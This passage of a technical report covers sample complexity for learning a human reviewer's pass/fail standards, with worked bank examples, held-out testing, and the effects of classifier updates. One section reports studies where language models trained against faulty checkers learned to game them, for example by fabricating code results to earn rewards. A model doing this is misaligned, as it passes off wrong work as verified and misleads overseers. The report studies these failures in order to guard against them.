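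We can picture the passed cases as points on a sheet of paper with a rubber band stretched around them. The passed case q lies on the band, and its two neighbours there, p and r, both have a higher total than q under the reviewer's linear rule. Moving from q towards p or r therefore raises the total, and so does any combination of the two moves. Every case in the wedge that opens from q towards p and r must then pass, so the program can label all of them without asking the reviewer. It does the same on the failed side, then repeats with the remaining cases. Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining cases, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

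With three or more features, comparisons don't help in the worst case, but they do help if no case lies extremely close to the boundary or if the features have limited precision. Kane and colleagues prove that with 20 yes/no features, the program can learn a linear rule's verdicts on all 1,048,576 combinations by asking on the order of 20² = 400 questions, up to logarithmic factors. If it can ask only for verdicts, it may have to ask about every combination.

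*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) shows that the program needs both comparisons and the freedom to choose its questions. For cases spread evenly over a ball, comparisons of randomly drawn cases still require order 1/ε examples, and choosing the questions but asking only for verdicts requires order (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)), which is (1/ε)^0.75 for 7 features. Combining comparisons with chosen questions reduces the count to order (d + log(1/δ))·log(1/ε), up to smaller factors, for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution.

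Comparisons provide information about the weights alone, because the offset cancels when we subtract one case's total from another's. Once the program has the weights, it can find the offset with a binary search. This method works only if the reviewer compares cases by the same weighted total that determines the verdicts. A comparison also involves reading two applications, so it may take as much work as two judgements.

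### Spending 1,000 judgements

A bank with a budget of 1,000 judgements could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone judges a case, set the targets for missed failures and false alarms, and choose the features and the class of rules.
2. Draw 100 outputs at random and have the reviewer judge each one twice, some weeks apart (200 judgements). This gives rough estimates of the failure rate and the noise rate. If several reviewers will take part, have a second reviewer provide the second judgements, and decide whether to learn one function or several. The bank can still change the features at this point, provided it doesn't use the pilot judgements for training.
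3. Draw another 265 outputs at random as a test set, with one judgement each. They are enough to estimate how often a fixed rule disagrees with the reviewer's marks to within 0.1. The program must not see them during training, and they have to be a random sample even if the training cases are not.
4. Use the remaining 535 judgements for training. If failures are common, judge 535 fresh random outputs once each. For conjunctions, this is enough for an error of 0.1 at noise rates up to about 0.12. If failures are rare, spend half of the judgements on outputs that seem likely to fail, and reweight the sample.
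5. If the noise rate may be as high as 0.2, random sampling needs 924 judgements for conjunctions, which is over budget. The bank can instead judge each of the 20 special cases 25 times, if it can find or construct them. Linear rules need 1,728 random judgements even without noise, so a bank that uses them has to rely on the test set for its guarantee.

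## Checking the count against data

The counts so far come from proofs, which usually overestimate how many judgements a learning program needs. The bank can compare the counts with data in three ways. A held-out set of judgements tests one learned function. A learning curve shows how the error falls as the program gets more judgements. A simulation with a known rule tests the bound by measuring how often the program misses its target.

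### A case that we can solve by hand

For very simple rules, we can calculate the exact number of judgements and compare it with the bound. One example is the threshold rule, where the learned cutoff is the lowest score that the reviewer passed.

As before, the program misses its target only if no judged case falls in the strip of scores just above the true cutoff that holds a share ε of all cases. If scores vary continuously and the reviewer passes more than a share ε of cases, the chance of this is exactly

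P(error > ε) = (1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.1, (1 − ε)^m is 0.0108 after m = 43 judgements and 0.0097 after 44, so 44 are enough for δ = 0.01. The 1989 VC bound, with d = 1, requires 562.

The bound is correct but loose here. After 562 judgements, it guarantees that the chance of missing the target is at most 0.01, while the actual chance is about 2 in 10^26.

Little of the gap comes from the choice of program. A program that picks any cutoff between the highest failed score and the lowest passed one needs only 51 judgements, because it can miss the target only if the strip just above the true cutoff or the matching strip below it contains no judged outputs. Most of the gap comes from the proof, which has to cover every class with VC dimension 1 and treats bad rules as if no two could fit all the judgements at once. In fact, if a cutoff that is wrong on 15 percent of cases fits all the judgements,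 so does every cutoff between it and the true one.

### Testing one learned function

A held-out test takes four steps:

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of m judgements.
2. Train the program on the other judgements only.
3. Fix the learned rule, run it on the held-out cases and count its mistakes, k.
4. Calculate which error rates are compatible with k mistakes in m cases.

The last step uses the binomial distribution. If the rule's true error is p, then

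P(at most k mistakes) = the sum of C(m, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(m−i) for i from 0 to k.

The upper end of the exact 95 percent interval is the mistake rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes, where k is the number observed, is 2.5 percent. The lower end is the p at which the probability of k or more mistakes is 2.5 percent, or zero if k is 0. With 10 mistakes in 50 cases, the interval runs from 10 to 34 percent.

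If the bank only needs an upper limit on the error, it can assign the whole failure probability δ to that limit. To show that the error is at most 0.1 with δ = 0.01, it needs 44 held-out judgements if the rule makes no mistakes, 64 if it makes one and 81 if it makes two. The bank has to fix the size of the set in advance, because if it kept adding cases until the rule passed, a bad rule would get many chances to pass by luck.

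The exact calculation is much more useful than Hoeffding's inequality when mistakes are rare. With the 265 held-out judgements from the budget of 1,000, a rule can make up to 15 mistakes and still pass the test under the exact calculation, but only one under Hoeffding's inequality.

Testing several rules on the same set weakens the result. If the bank tries ten rules and keeps the best, it should divide δ by ten, which raises the number of held-out judgements needed for a rule without mistakes from 44 to 66. When some marks are wrong, the test measures how often a rule disagrees with the marks rather than with the acceptability function.

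The bank can also use the training judgements to limit the error rate. For a finite class, it uses the same binomial formula with δ/|H| in place of δ, because the program could have returned any rule in the class. Suppose the best conjunction disagrees with 20 of 535 training judgements, or 3.7 percent. The formula then gives a limit of 11 percent, compared with 17 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. A held-out set of 265 judgements with 10 mistakes, about the same rate, gives a tighter limit of 7.5 percent, but those judgements can't be used for training.

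In *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, Langford calculated limits on the true error of decision trees and neural networks for real-world problems, and gave a technique for combining such bounds with held-out tests. A simple way is to give each limit half of the failure probability and use the lower limit.

### Drawing a learning curve

To see whether more judgements would help, the bank can plot the average error against the number of training judgements:

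1. Set aside the held-out judgements, and choose several training sizes, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400.
2. For each size, draw that many of the remaining judgements at random, train the program on them, and measure its error on the held-out cases.
3. Repeat this with new draws and average the errors at each size.
4. Fit a formula to the averages and use it to estimate the error at larger sizes.

A common choice of formula is a power law such as

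error(n) = a + b·(n + s)^(−c),

where a is the level that the error approaches. For example, if the fitted curve is 0.07 + 7/n, the average error is 0.14 after 100 judgements and 0.105 after 200. It reaches 0.1 after 234, but no number of judgements brings it down to 0.05. The program may be using a class that is too small, or some of the marks may be wrong.

The curve shows the average error, while a PAC guarantee bounds the error in all but the unluckiest 1 percent of samples. For the threshold rule, the average error is about 1/(n + 1), or 2.2 percent after 44 judgements, but roughly one sample in a hundred still gives an error above 10 percent. A bank that stopped collecting when the average reached 10 percent would have only about nine judgements, and its error would exceed 10 percent in 39 percent of samples. The spread between repeated draws gives some idea of this risk, but draws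 from the same few hundred judgements overlap, so they vary less than independent samples would.

Extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for 28 learning programs on 265 datasets, with up to 25 repeats at each training size. They call a curve well-behaved if the error never rises as data are added and each additional example helps less than the one before. About 14 percent of the curves clearly broke one of these conditions, almost twice the share in earlier estimates.

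The true share could be higher, because Yan and colleagues counted a violation only when they were confident that it wasn't due to chance. They compared every pair of training sizes and tested whether the largest increase in error was significant, correcting for the number of pairs. With 40 training sizes, there are 780 pairs, so the correction lowers a significance level of 0.05 to 0.00006.

The share of ill-behaved curves varied widely between programs. It was 1.5 percent for decision trees, 5.3 percent for logistic regression and 5.7 percent for linear support vector machines, but 58.1 percent for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. On some curves the error rose to a peak before falling again. On others it fell suddenly after a long flat stretch, or rose and never came back down. For the Fisher classifier, a classical linear method, theory predicts the worst peak when the number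 of training examples equals the number of features. A bank using this method with 100 features could therefore see the error rise as it approached 100 judgements, and wrongly conclude that more judgements were useless.

Rescaling the features rarely fixed these problems, and the usual formulas fitted the ill-behaved curves poorly. None of this contradicts the PAC bounds, which set an upper limit on the error but allow it to rise and fall below that limit.

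### Simulating a known rule

With real judgements, the bank can't tell how often the program would miss the target, because it has only one sample and doesn't know the acceptability function. A simulation avoids both problems:

1. Choose a rule from the class to act as the reviewer, and a distribution of cases.
2. Draw n cases and mark them with the rule.
3. Train the program and measure its error, either exactly or on a large number of fresh cases.
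4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the error exceeds ε.
5. Compare this share with δ, then try other rules, distributions and values of n.

Checking that a failure probability is below 0.01 takes many runs. If 459 runs in one setting all meet the target, the bank can conclude with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability in that setting is below 0.01. This doesn't guarantee the same result in other settings, so the bank should also test difficult ones.

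The number of judgements needed to learn a conjunction depends heavily on the reviewer's rule and the mix of cases. Suppose the reviewer requires 3 of the 20 features, and each feature is a yes half the time, independently of the others. The elimination method then needs only about 75 judgements for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. In a harder setting, the reviewer passes everything, each of the 20 cases with exactly one no has probability 0.0112, and all other cases have only yeses. The program fails every one-no case it hasn't seen, so it misses the target if nine or more of them are absent from the sample. Avoiding this takes about 140 judgements, not far below the 176 from the counting argument. A bank that ran only the first simulation might conclude that about half the judgements it needs would be enough.

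Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, used simulations to compare average errors with VC bounds. One of their rules returned 1 when more than half of 50 yes/no inputs were yes. Another took 50 numbers between 0 and 1 and returned 1 when their sum was above 25. Both are linear rules on 50 features, with VC dimension 51, so they have the same bound. The 1989 formula gives a bound of about 28,700 examples to reach an error of 0.1.

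Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 simple networks at each of several sample sizes from 40 to 500, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. With yes/no inputs, the error fell exponentially, so each halving took the same number of additional examples. With numerical inputs, it fell like 1/n, so halving it required doubling the number of examples. All the measured errors were below the bounds, and for numerical inputs they were below by a roughly constant factor, so the bound correctly described how the error shrinks. More complicated rules and networks showed a similar contrast, though the exponential fit was less certain there. The experiments don't test δ, because they measured average errors and not how often a network missed a target.

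Some statistical theories predict that error falls exponentially when the class has a gap, meaning that no rule has a small but nonzero error. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) reported finding no evidence of such a gap in their experiments. As an artificial example of a gap, suppose each rule lists some of 20 yes/no features and passes a case when an even number of the listed features are yes. There are 2^20 such rules. If all feature combinations are equally likely, any two rules disagree on exactly half of the cases, so every wrong rule has an error of 0.5 and fits n judgements with probability 2^(−n). After 10 judgements, about a thousand wrong rules still fit, and the program is almost certain to choose one of them. The chance that any wrong rule fits 27 judgements is at most 2^20/2^27, or 0.8 percent, so by then the program almost certainly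 has the right rule.

*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, develops a theory of learning curves that covers such sudden drops as well as power laws. The theory's bounds can be much tighter than the VC bounds. In the example, the improvement from 185 judgements to 27 depends on knowing how often the rules disagree. The bank doesn't know the distribution of cases, but it can estimate the disagreement rates from its unjudged applications.

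### The COMPAS experiment

In their 2022 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla included an experiment using data from an earlier study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had asked 400 crowd workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Dressel and Farid took 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS records gathered by the news organisation ProPublica and divided them into 20 sets of 50. Each worker read short descriptions of the defendants in one randomly chosen set and answered yes or no to whether each person would commit another crime within two years.

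The original data recorded only whether each answer was correct, so Telukunta and Nadendla first recovered the answers. They then trained logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines to predict each worker's answers. Logistic regression did best, with accuracy above 80 percent for 249 of the 400 workers (62 percent).

The result suggests that simple rules can imitate many people's predictions fairly well, but the experiment doesn't test the paper's theorem or any other count. The workers gave full predictions, not verdicts on a classifier's output. With two possible outputs, we can convert one into the other, but a worker who sees the classifier's decision first may answer differently. Telukunta and Nadendla also never varied the number of judgements, calculated a bound to compare with the results, or described a split between training and test cases. If they measured accuracy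 on the training cases, the figures overstate how well the rules would predict new answers. They also didn't compare the programs with a constant prediction, which would be more than 80 percent accurate for any worker who gave the same answer for at least 41 of the 50 defendants.

Fifty judgements are also very few by the standards of the theory. For the conjunctions over 20 features, 50 judgements without mistakes guarantee an error of at most

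(13.86 + 4.61) / 50 = 0.37,

with δ = 0.01. (Using (1 − ε)^n instead of the approximation e^(−εn) reduces this to 0.31.) For linear rules on 7 features, the double-sample bound guarantees nothing at all with 50 judgements. An accuracy of 80 percent is better than these guarantees but doesn't contradict them.

The accuracy figures are imprecise too. Even if all 50 cases were held out from training, 40 correct predictions would be compatible with a true accuracy from 66 to 90 percent. If a program trained on 40 cases and got 8 of the other 10 right, the range would be 44 to 97 percent. Chance therefore affects how many workers end up above the 80 percent line. A rule with a true accuracy of 78 percent would exceed 80 percent on 50 new cases about three times in ten.

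The workers' standards may also have changed during the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that Dressel and Farid told each worker after every answer whether it was correct. In their own experiments, Lin and colleagues randomly chose which participants would get this feedback. On the same COMPAS data, accuracy was 64 percent with feedback and 62 percent without. For violent crime, which 11 percent of defendants went on to commit, accuracy was 83 percent with feedback and 60 percent without, and participants who got feedback became more accurate over the series. A worker who is still learning may answer the same case differently at the start and at the end, so there may be no fixed rule for the program to learn.

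When Telukunta and Nadendla grouped defendants with similar descriptions, no worker gave the same answer within every group, although most did so in 80 to 90 percent of the groups. A program that used only the grouped descriptions could not fit any worker perfectly, so the counts for noisy labels, or for classes that may not contain the right rule, would be more appropriate than those for perfect judgements.

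To test the count of 185 directly, we could collect 450 judgements of a classifier's outputs from each of 400 reviewers. For each reviewer, we would train the program on 25, 50, 100 and finally 185 judgements, and measure its error on the 265 not used for training. If every reviewer followed a conjunction without mistakes, we would expect at most about four of the 400 learned rules to have a true error above 0.1 after 185 judgements.

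### Simulated disagreement and kidney ratings

In their 2023 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla reused the same 400 workers' answers to study pass/fail feedback more directly. They recorded a disagreement whenever a worker's yes or no differed from the COMPAS prediction, assuming the workers had seen that prediction. They used these simulated disagreements to estimate three fairness measures that pass/fail feedback can't determine when there are more than two outputs.

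Because the answers were binary, the estimates could be compared with the true values. The average error was 12 percentage points for equal opportunity, 17 for predictive equality and 15 for the overall misclassification rate. Predictive equality compares how often each group gets a certain output when the worker would have given a different one. The misclassification rate is one minus the equal opportunity rate. However, using binary answers also removed the ambiguity that the method is meant to handle.

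Some of the true values fell outside the calculated bounds, most often for the misclassification rate. Telukunta and Nadendla's inequality for that rate is reversed. If the equal opportunity rate is at least 11 percent, the misclassification rate is at most 89 percent, but their formula makes it at least 89 percent. They suggest that people's reasoning may depart from the rules of probability, but the bounds for equal opportunity follow from arithmetic on the shares of cases, so they hold even for irrational answers.

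The next study collected new opinions about a model that predicts whether a patient will be offered and accept a donated kidney. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, recruited 85 people online and used the answers of 75, after excluding eight who had technical problems and two who failed attention checks. Each person saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, in tables that showed the model's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. For each donor, participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then with respect to age, gender and race.

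Telukunta and colleagues assumed that people base such ratings on a weighted mix of six fairness measures, and looked for the single set of weights that best matched everyone's ratings. Equal accuracy across groups got the largest weight, between 0.38 and 0.48 depending on whether the groups were defined by age, gender or race. The study fitted these weights to existing ratings and didn't test them on new participants or cases.

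The study varied the amount of data only in a simulation, where groups of 25 to 100 people each rated 5, 10 or 15 cases. Adding people or cases barely improved the fit, but this doesn't show that 25 people are enough. The simulation gave each person different random preferences, so one shared set of weights could never match them all, however much data was added. The program also failed to converge properly when it started from equal weights. The simulation's curve is not a learning curve in the sense used above, because it measures how well the weights fitted the ratings, not how well they predicted new ones.

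### Judgements about pairs of people

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) uses judgements about pairs of people instead of single outputs. Each of 43 students saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and was asked whether the two should get the same prediction. The students saw no predictions or outcomes. Altogether, they answered yes for 1,432 pairs.

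For each student, a program then looked for the most accurate predictor of reoffending that respected the student's pairs. Without any fairness requirement, the predictor was wrong on 32 percent of defendants. At an intermediate level of strictness, the predictors' error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students who had marked about 16 pairs. When the program was allowed to ignore some of the 1,432 pairs, it returned to the 32 percent error rate by violating roughly a quarter of them.

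This learning problem differs from the bank's. The program learned to predict reoffending, with the judgements as constraints, and did not try to predict how a student would judge a new pair. A pair judgement also doesn't specify which prediction either person should get. Two students could agree that a pair deserves equal treatment even if one would call both defendants high-risk and the other would call both low-risk.

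Jung and colleagues prove that the rate of fairness violations on a large enough sample is close to the rate on new pairs. Partly for this reason, they measured accuracy and fairness only on the data used for training. But the theorem gives no guarantee at the size of their study. Its limit on the failure probability contains the term

8·(2en/d)^(dk)·exp(−nε²/32), with k = ln(2n²)/(8ε²) + 1,

where n is the number of individual records and the two violation rates may differ by up to 2ε. The study had 5,829 records. Even for a class with VC dimension 1 and ε = 0.5, which allows the rates to differ by a full 100 percentage points, this term is far above 1. The experiment therefore shows how the method behaves on known pairs, and neither the theorem nor the data show how it would do on new ones.

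*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) derives the number of answers needed for a related task, which is to adjust an existing set of scores to a community's standards while keeping the largest change to any score as small as possible. The community says which pairs of people are similar and how far apart their scores may be. In one family of examples, questions about similarity alone are enough to find an adjustment whose largest change is at most twice the smallest possible, and the number of answers doesn't grow with the number of people. This result requires very small permitted gaps between scores and some prior knowledge of how people respond.

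Getting within a factor 1 + α of the smallest adjustment also takes questions about the permitted gap. For n people, the number of answers is then of order

n²·ln(1/δ) / α²

in the worst case, if the answers are noisy in a particular way. Going from 10 percent above the minimum to 5 percent takes four times as many answers, and so does doubling the number of people. A community that can accept the rougher adjustment avoids this cost entirely.

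## Using the learned function after the classifier changes

A PAC guarantee holds only for input-output pairs drawn from the same distribution as the judged ones, so an update to the classifier can invalidate it. The risk depends on how many outputs change and on whether something makes the new outputs more likely to be ones the learned function misjudges.

### How far the error can rise

Suppose the bank has learned a function h whose error is at most ε on pairs (x, g(x)). The vendor then replaces g with a new version, g′, that gives a different output on a share c of applications. Where the output stays the same, the pair is the same too, so h is wrong about it only if it was wrong before. This happens on at most a share ε of applications. Where the output changes, h could be wrong every time. Therefore

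P(h is wrong about (x, g′(x))) ≤ P(h is wrong about (x, g(x))) + P(g′(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ ε + c.

In the running example, ε is 0.1. If the update changes 15 percent of the outputs, the error can rise to 0.25.

The error can get that high. Suppose 15 percent of applicants have a short credit history and the old version denied them all. One of the 20 features is "did not approve an applicant with a short credit history". It was a yes in every judged case, so the elimination method never removed it. The new version approves all these applicants and the reviewer accepts these approvals, but the learned conjunction fails them all. If the conjunction was already wrong on 10 percent of cases, all of them among other applicants, it is now wrong on 25 percent.

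If the decisions are approve/deny and the reviewer passes only exact matches, the bank can avoid this by learning to predict the reviewer's own label and comparing that prediction with the classifier's output. The error of this rule is the same for every classifier (see the section on features).

The bank can measure c without the reviewer by running both versions on unjudged applications and counting how often they disagree. It can't work out c from the two versions' accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are 90 and 91 percent accurate. They may disagree on anywhere from 1 percent of cases to 19 percent, the sum of their error rates. Large changes are common in language models. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that performance reliably changed on 21 percent of benchmark questions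 after a minor update to one small model, and on 28 percent after a generational update to another.

A bank that expects small updates can learn a conjunction with ε = 0.05, which takes 370 judgements. The error then stays within 0.1 after any update that changes at most 5 percent of outputs. If an update changes more than 10 percent, this bound can't guarantee an error within 0.1, however many judgements of the old version the bank has.

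### Filtering outputs

The bound of ε + c holds for any update, but c can approach 1 when the learned function influences which outputs appear. Suppose the bank switches to a language model that writes a short justification for each decision, and the reviewer passes or fails the justification. The model writes a different one each time it runs. The bank uses the learned function as a filter and reruns the model whenever the function rejects a justification.

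Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this procedure when the tries are independent. Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable, τ the share of acceptable outputs that the filter passes, and f the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes. Each try then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance that N tries produce an acceptable output that passes the filter is

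(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More tries bring this closer to τp/s, the share of passed outputs that are acceptable, but never above it.

For example, suppose the filter passes 90 percent of acceptable outputs and 10 percent of unacceptable ones, so its error is 0.1 whatever p is. On an easy application, where 70 percent of the model's justifications are acceptable, about 95 percent of those that pass are acceptable. On a hard application, where only 5 percent are acceptable, only 32 percent of those that pass are. The bank sends out a bad justification for the hard application 9.5 percent of the time with a single try, and about 65 percent of the time with up to 20 tries.

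Needing many tries to get a pass is therefore a warning sign. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more tries a pass takes, the larger the expected share of bad outputs among those that pass. For example, a filter might pass every acceptable output and 10 percent of the rest. If half of the tries pass, 11 percent of the passed outputs are bad, and if only one in eight passes, 78 percent are bad.

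### Training on the learned function's verdicts

The risk is even greater if the bank or the vendor trains the model to produce outputs that the learned function passes. In the filtering example, the model doesn't change, so bad outputs pass only by chance. Training makes the model more likely to repeat outputs that passed before, including bad ones that the function passed by mistake.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by training two small language models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty checkers. When the mistakes were random, the models learned more slowly than with a correct checker but ended up about as accurate. When the checker passed wrong answers that were close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the reward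 could do little to improve the models further.

Another checker passed any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to open with it and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and then made up the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy ended at 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a checker that had no faults.

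The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with a lower error rate made accuracy collapse, while one with a higher rate only stopped it from improving. A small ε on the original outputs therefore doesn't show that a learned function is safe to train on.

A filter can also become less effective without anyone training a model against it, because better models make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger one's.

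A reward model learns from the original model's outputs, but as that model is trained further, the reward model has to score outputs that are less and less like the ones it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a change of distribution and corrects for it by retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on the examples that the current model is likely to produce. This clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

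### Learning never to accept a faulty argument

A different approach is to aim for a guarantee that holds for every output, not just typical ones. Balcan and colleagues study this for verifiers, programs that check an argument step by step. A verifier takes a problem and the first few steps of a solution, and outputs yes if the latest step is legitimate and no otherwise. It accepts the solution if it outputs yes at every step.

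Their weakest goal is a small average error on solutions from a fixed distribution. For a finite class H, the earlier counting argument applies, so the number of labelled solutions grows only with log|H|. For a class of VC dimension d and solutions of up to T steps, the number is of order

(d·log T + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The factor log T appears because the verifier checks up to T partial solutions for each example.

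Balcan and colleagues warn that such a verifier is not secure against a program that retries. If the verifier rejects step 4, the program can replace that step and resubmit the solution until it passes. Each retry is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake, and the revised solutions no longer come from the distribution it learned from.

Their stronger goal is a verifier that is both sound and complete on most new problems. A sound verifier accepts no faulty solution, however unusual, and a complete one accepts all the correct solutions, or at least a large share of them. The problems must still come from a fixed distribution, but the solutions can come from anywhere.

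**With reference solutions**, this takes no more examples than the weaker goal. Suppose each problem has only a few correct solutions, an expert supplies all of them for the training problems, and there are finitely many possible steps. The learner can generate its own negative examples by adding every wrong next step to each partial correct solution. Every faulty solution departs from the correct ones at some step, so a verifier that rejects all these wrong steps rejects every faulty solution to that problem. The same counting argument then applies to whole problems instead of single solutions, and (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε problems are enough. However, the verifier also learns to reject valid solutions that the expert left out.

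The bank can use the same idea for risk scores. Suppose the reviewer marks all ten possible scores for each of 185 applications, and some conjunction matches their standards. With probability at least 0.99, any conjunction that fits all the marks is right about every score on at least 90 percent of new applications. This guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier, so it still holds after any update. The reviewer has to make 1,850 marks, but one who accepts a range of scores only has to name the lowest and highest for each application.

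The learner can need far more examples if it sees only one random correct solution to each problem and no faulty ones. It accepts a solution only if every verifier that fits the data accepts it. The true verifier fits the data, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution. But it may need a number of examples proportional to |H| before it accepts most of the correct ones.

Suppose each justification contains one of 1,000 stock phrases, all equally common, and the reviewer objects to exactly one of them. There are then 1,000 possible verifiers, one for each phrase that could be forbidden. Only 116 labelled justifications are enough to learn a verifier with an average error of 0.1. But each acceptable justification shows only that the phrase it contains is allowed, so after 250 of them, at least 750 phrases could still be the forbidden one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the acceptable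 justifications has to allow about 250 phrases it has never seen, and the chance that the forbidden phrase is among them is about one in three. Balcan and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that some classes need on the order of |H| examples, whatever the learning algorithm.

**Intersection-closed classes** avoid this problem. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its verifiers, it also contains the verifier that accepts exactly the outputs both accept. The class in the phrase example isn't intersection-closed, because combining two of its verifiers gives one that forbids two phrases, which the class doesn't contain. Adding all the missing combinations would give about 2^1000 verifiers, and the logarithm of that number is again proportional to 1,000.

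Conjunctions are intersection-closed because combining two of them gives another conjunction, which requires the features on both lists. Suppose the bank wants to accept at least 90 percent of the acceptable outputs on at least 90 percent of applications, with δ = 0.01. For a general class of 2^20 rules, the proof by Balcan and colleagues requires about 73 million acceptable examples. For conjunctions, 1,847 are enough. For any intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, the number is of order (d + log(1/δ)) divided by the product of the two error allowances, which are 10 percent each in this example. Boxes are also intersection-closed, but linear rules are not.

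The elimination method is this cautious procedure applied to conjunctions, so it is still guaranteed never to miss a failure after an update. This is why the update in the credit history example caused only false alarms. Retrying until an output passes this rule can't let a bad output through either. As before, all this holds only if the reviewer follows a conjunction and the marks are right.

### Learning from a program that adapts

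*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Problems and solutions arrive in any order, and whoever produces them may react to the verifier's earlier answers. After each answer, an expert reveals the first faulty step in the solution, if there is one. The verifier is measured by the total number of mistakes it makes rather than the number of examples it needs.

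If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the verifier makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 20 for a class of 2^20 rules.

A verifier that must never accept a faulty step has to reject whenever any remaining rule rejects. Each mistake may then eliminate only one rule, so the verifier can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,048,575. Some classes force |H| − 1 mistakes. In the phrase example, the verifier may have to reject 999 acceptable phrases before it can identify the forbidden one.

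Allowing even one false acceptance can greatly reduce the total number of mistakes. In the phrase example, the total falls from 999 to 1, because the verifier can accept everything until it accepts the forbidden phrase, and it makes no more mistakes after that. The table shows a general limit from the same paper, calculated here for any class of 2^20 rules.

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
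|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

For conjunctions, full safety does not increase the maximum number of mistakes. Each time the elimination method wrongly rejects an output, it removes at least one of the 20 features from its rule, so it makes at most 20 mistakes.

*Verify to Amplify* also shows how to make a weak program reliable by filtering each step instead of the finished solution. If a program has at least a 30 percent chance of producing each correct next step in a 10-step solution, it might get the whole solution right only about 6 times in a million without help. With a verifier that is always right, up to 24 tries per step are enough to complete a correct solution 99 percent of the time. A learned verifier sometimes makes mistakes, so the system may also output "I don't know" or a faulty solution. The limit on faulty solutions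 depends on the verifier's false acceptances and is zero if there are none.

The verifier has to train on solutions that the program produces in response to the verifier's own answers, because training on solutions produced with a perfect verifier may not be enough. Suppose the program proposes a certain bad step only after someone has wrongly rejected a good one. A perfect verifier never rejects a good step, so the bad step never appears in the training data. The learned verifier will sometimes reject good steps, and the program will then propose a bad step that was missing from the verifier's training data. A bank that uses its learned function as a filter should therefore collect judgements from the filtered system as it runs, including the retries.

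### What to do after an update

Before relying on the learned function again, the bank should run the new version on the applications it has already had judged. Where the output is the same, the old judgement still applies. With c = 0.15, about 28 of the 185 outputs used to learn a conjunction will have changed, and the reviewer has to judge only those. The bank can then relearn the rule from all 185 and get the original guarantee for the new version. For linear rules, about 259 of the 1,728 outputs need a new judgement. This works only if the reviewer's standards and the mix of applicants have not changed, and the vendor did not use the judged applications to build the update.

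Alternatively, the bank can keep the old function and test it only on changed outputs. If it gets all 44 of a random sample right, its error on changed outputs is at most 0.1, with failure probability 0.01. The total error is then at most 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.115, with a combined failure probability of 0.02. The reviewer's judgements are hard to replace here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that identify questions the old version of a language model got right and the new version gets wrong, and found none that worked in general.

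The bank should also judge a fresh random sample after each update, since the applicants or the reviewer may have changed too. It needs to set the trigger for relearning in advance, and can use the limits from the held-out tests, which are more than 2 mistakes in 81 judgements or more than 15 in 265. The smaller test raises many false alarms. A function that is wrong on 3 percent of cases would fail it 44 percent of the time, but would fail the larger one less than 1 percent of the time. If the bank wants the results of all its tests over ten updates to hold at once, it should use a failure probability of 0.001 for each test.

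When the function is used as a filter, the sample should come from the outputs that passed, because the bank acts on those. If the vendor trains the classifier on the function's pass/fail results, the bank has to repeat the check during training and should keep a set of judgements that the vendor never sees.

An auditor who cares only about a rate, such as the gap in approvals between two groups, may be able to approve some updates in advance. In Ajarra and Basu's *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the owner tells the auditor which class of models the next version will come from. The auditor uses the judged sample to find models in that class that keep the audited rate close to its current value. This method leaves the owner more freedom than a rule that fixes every audited decision, but it doesn't show which individual decisions a reviewer would pass.

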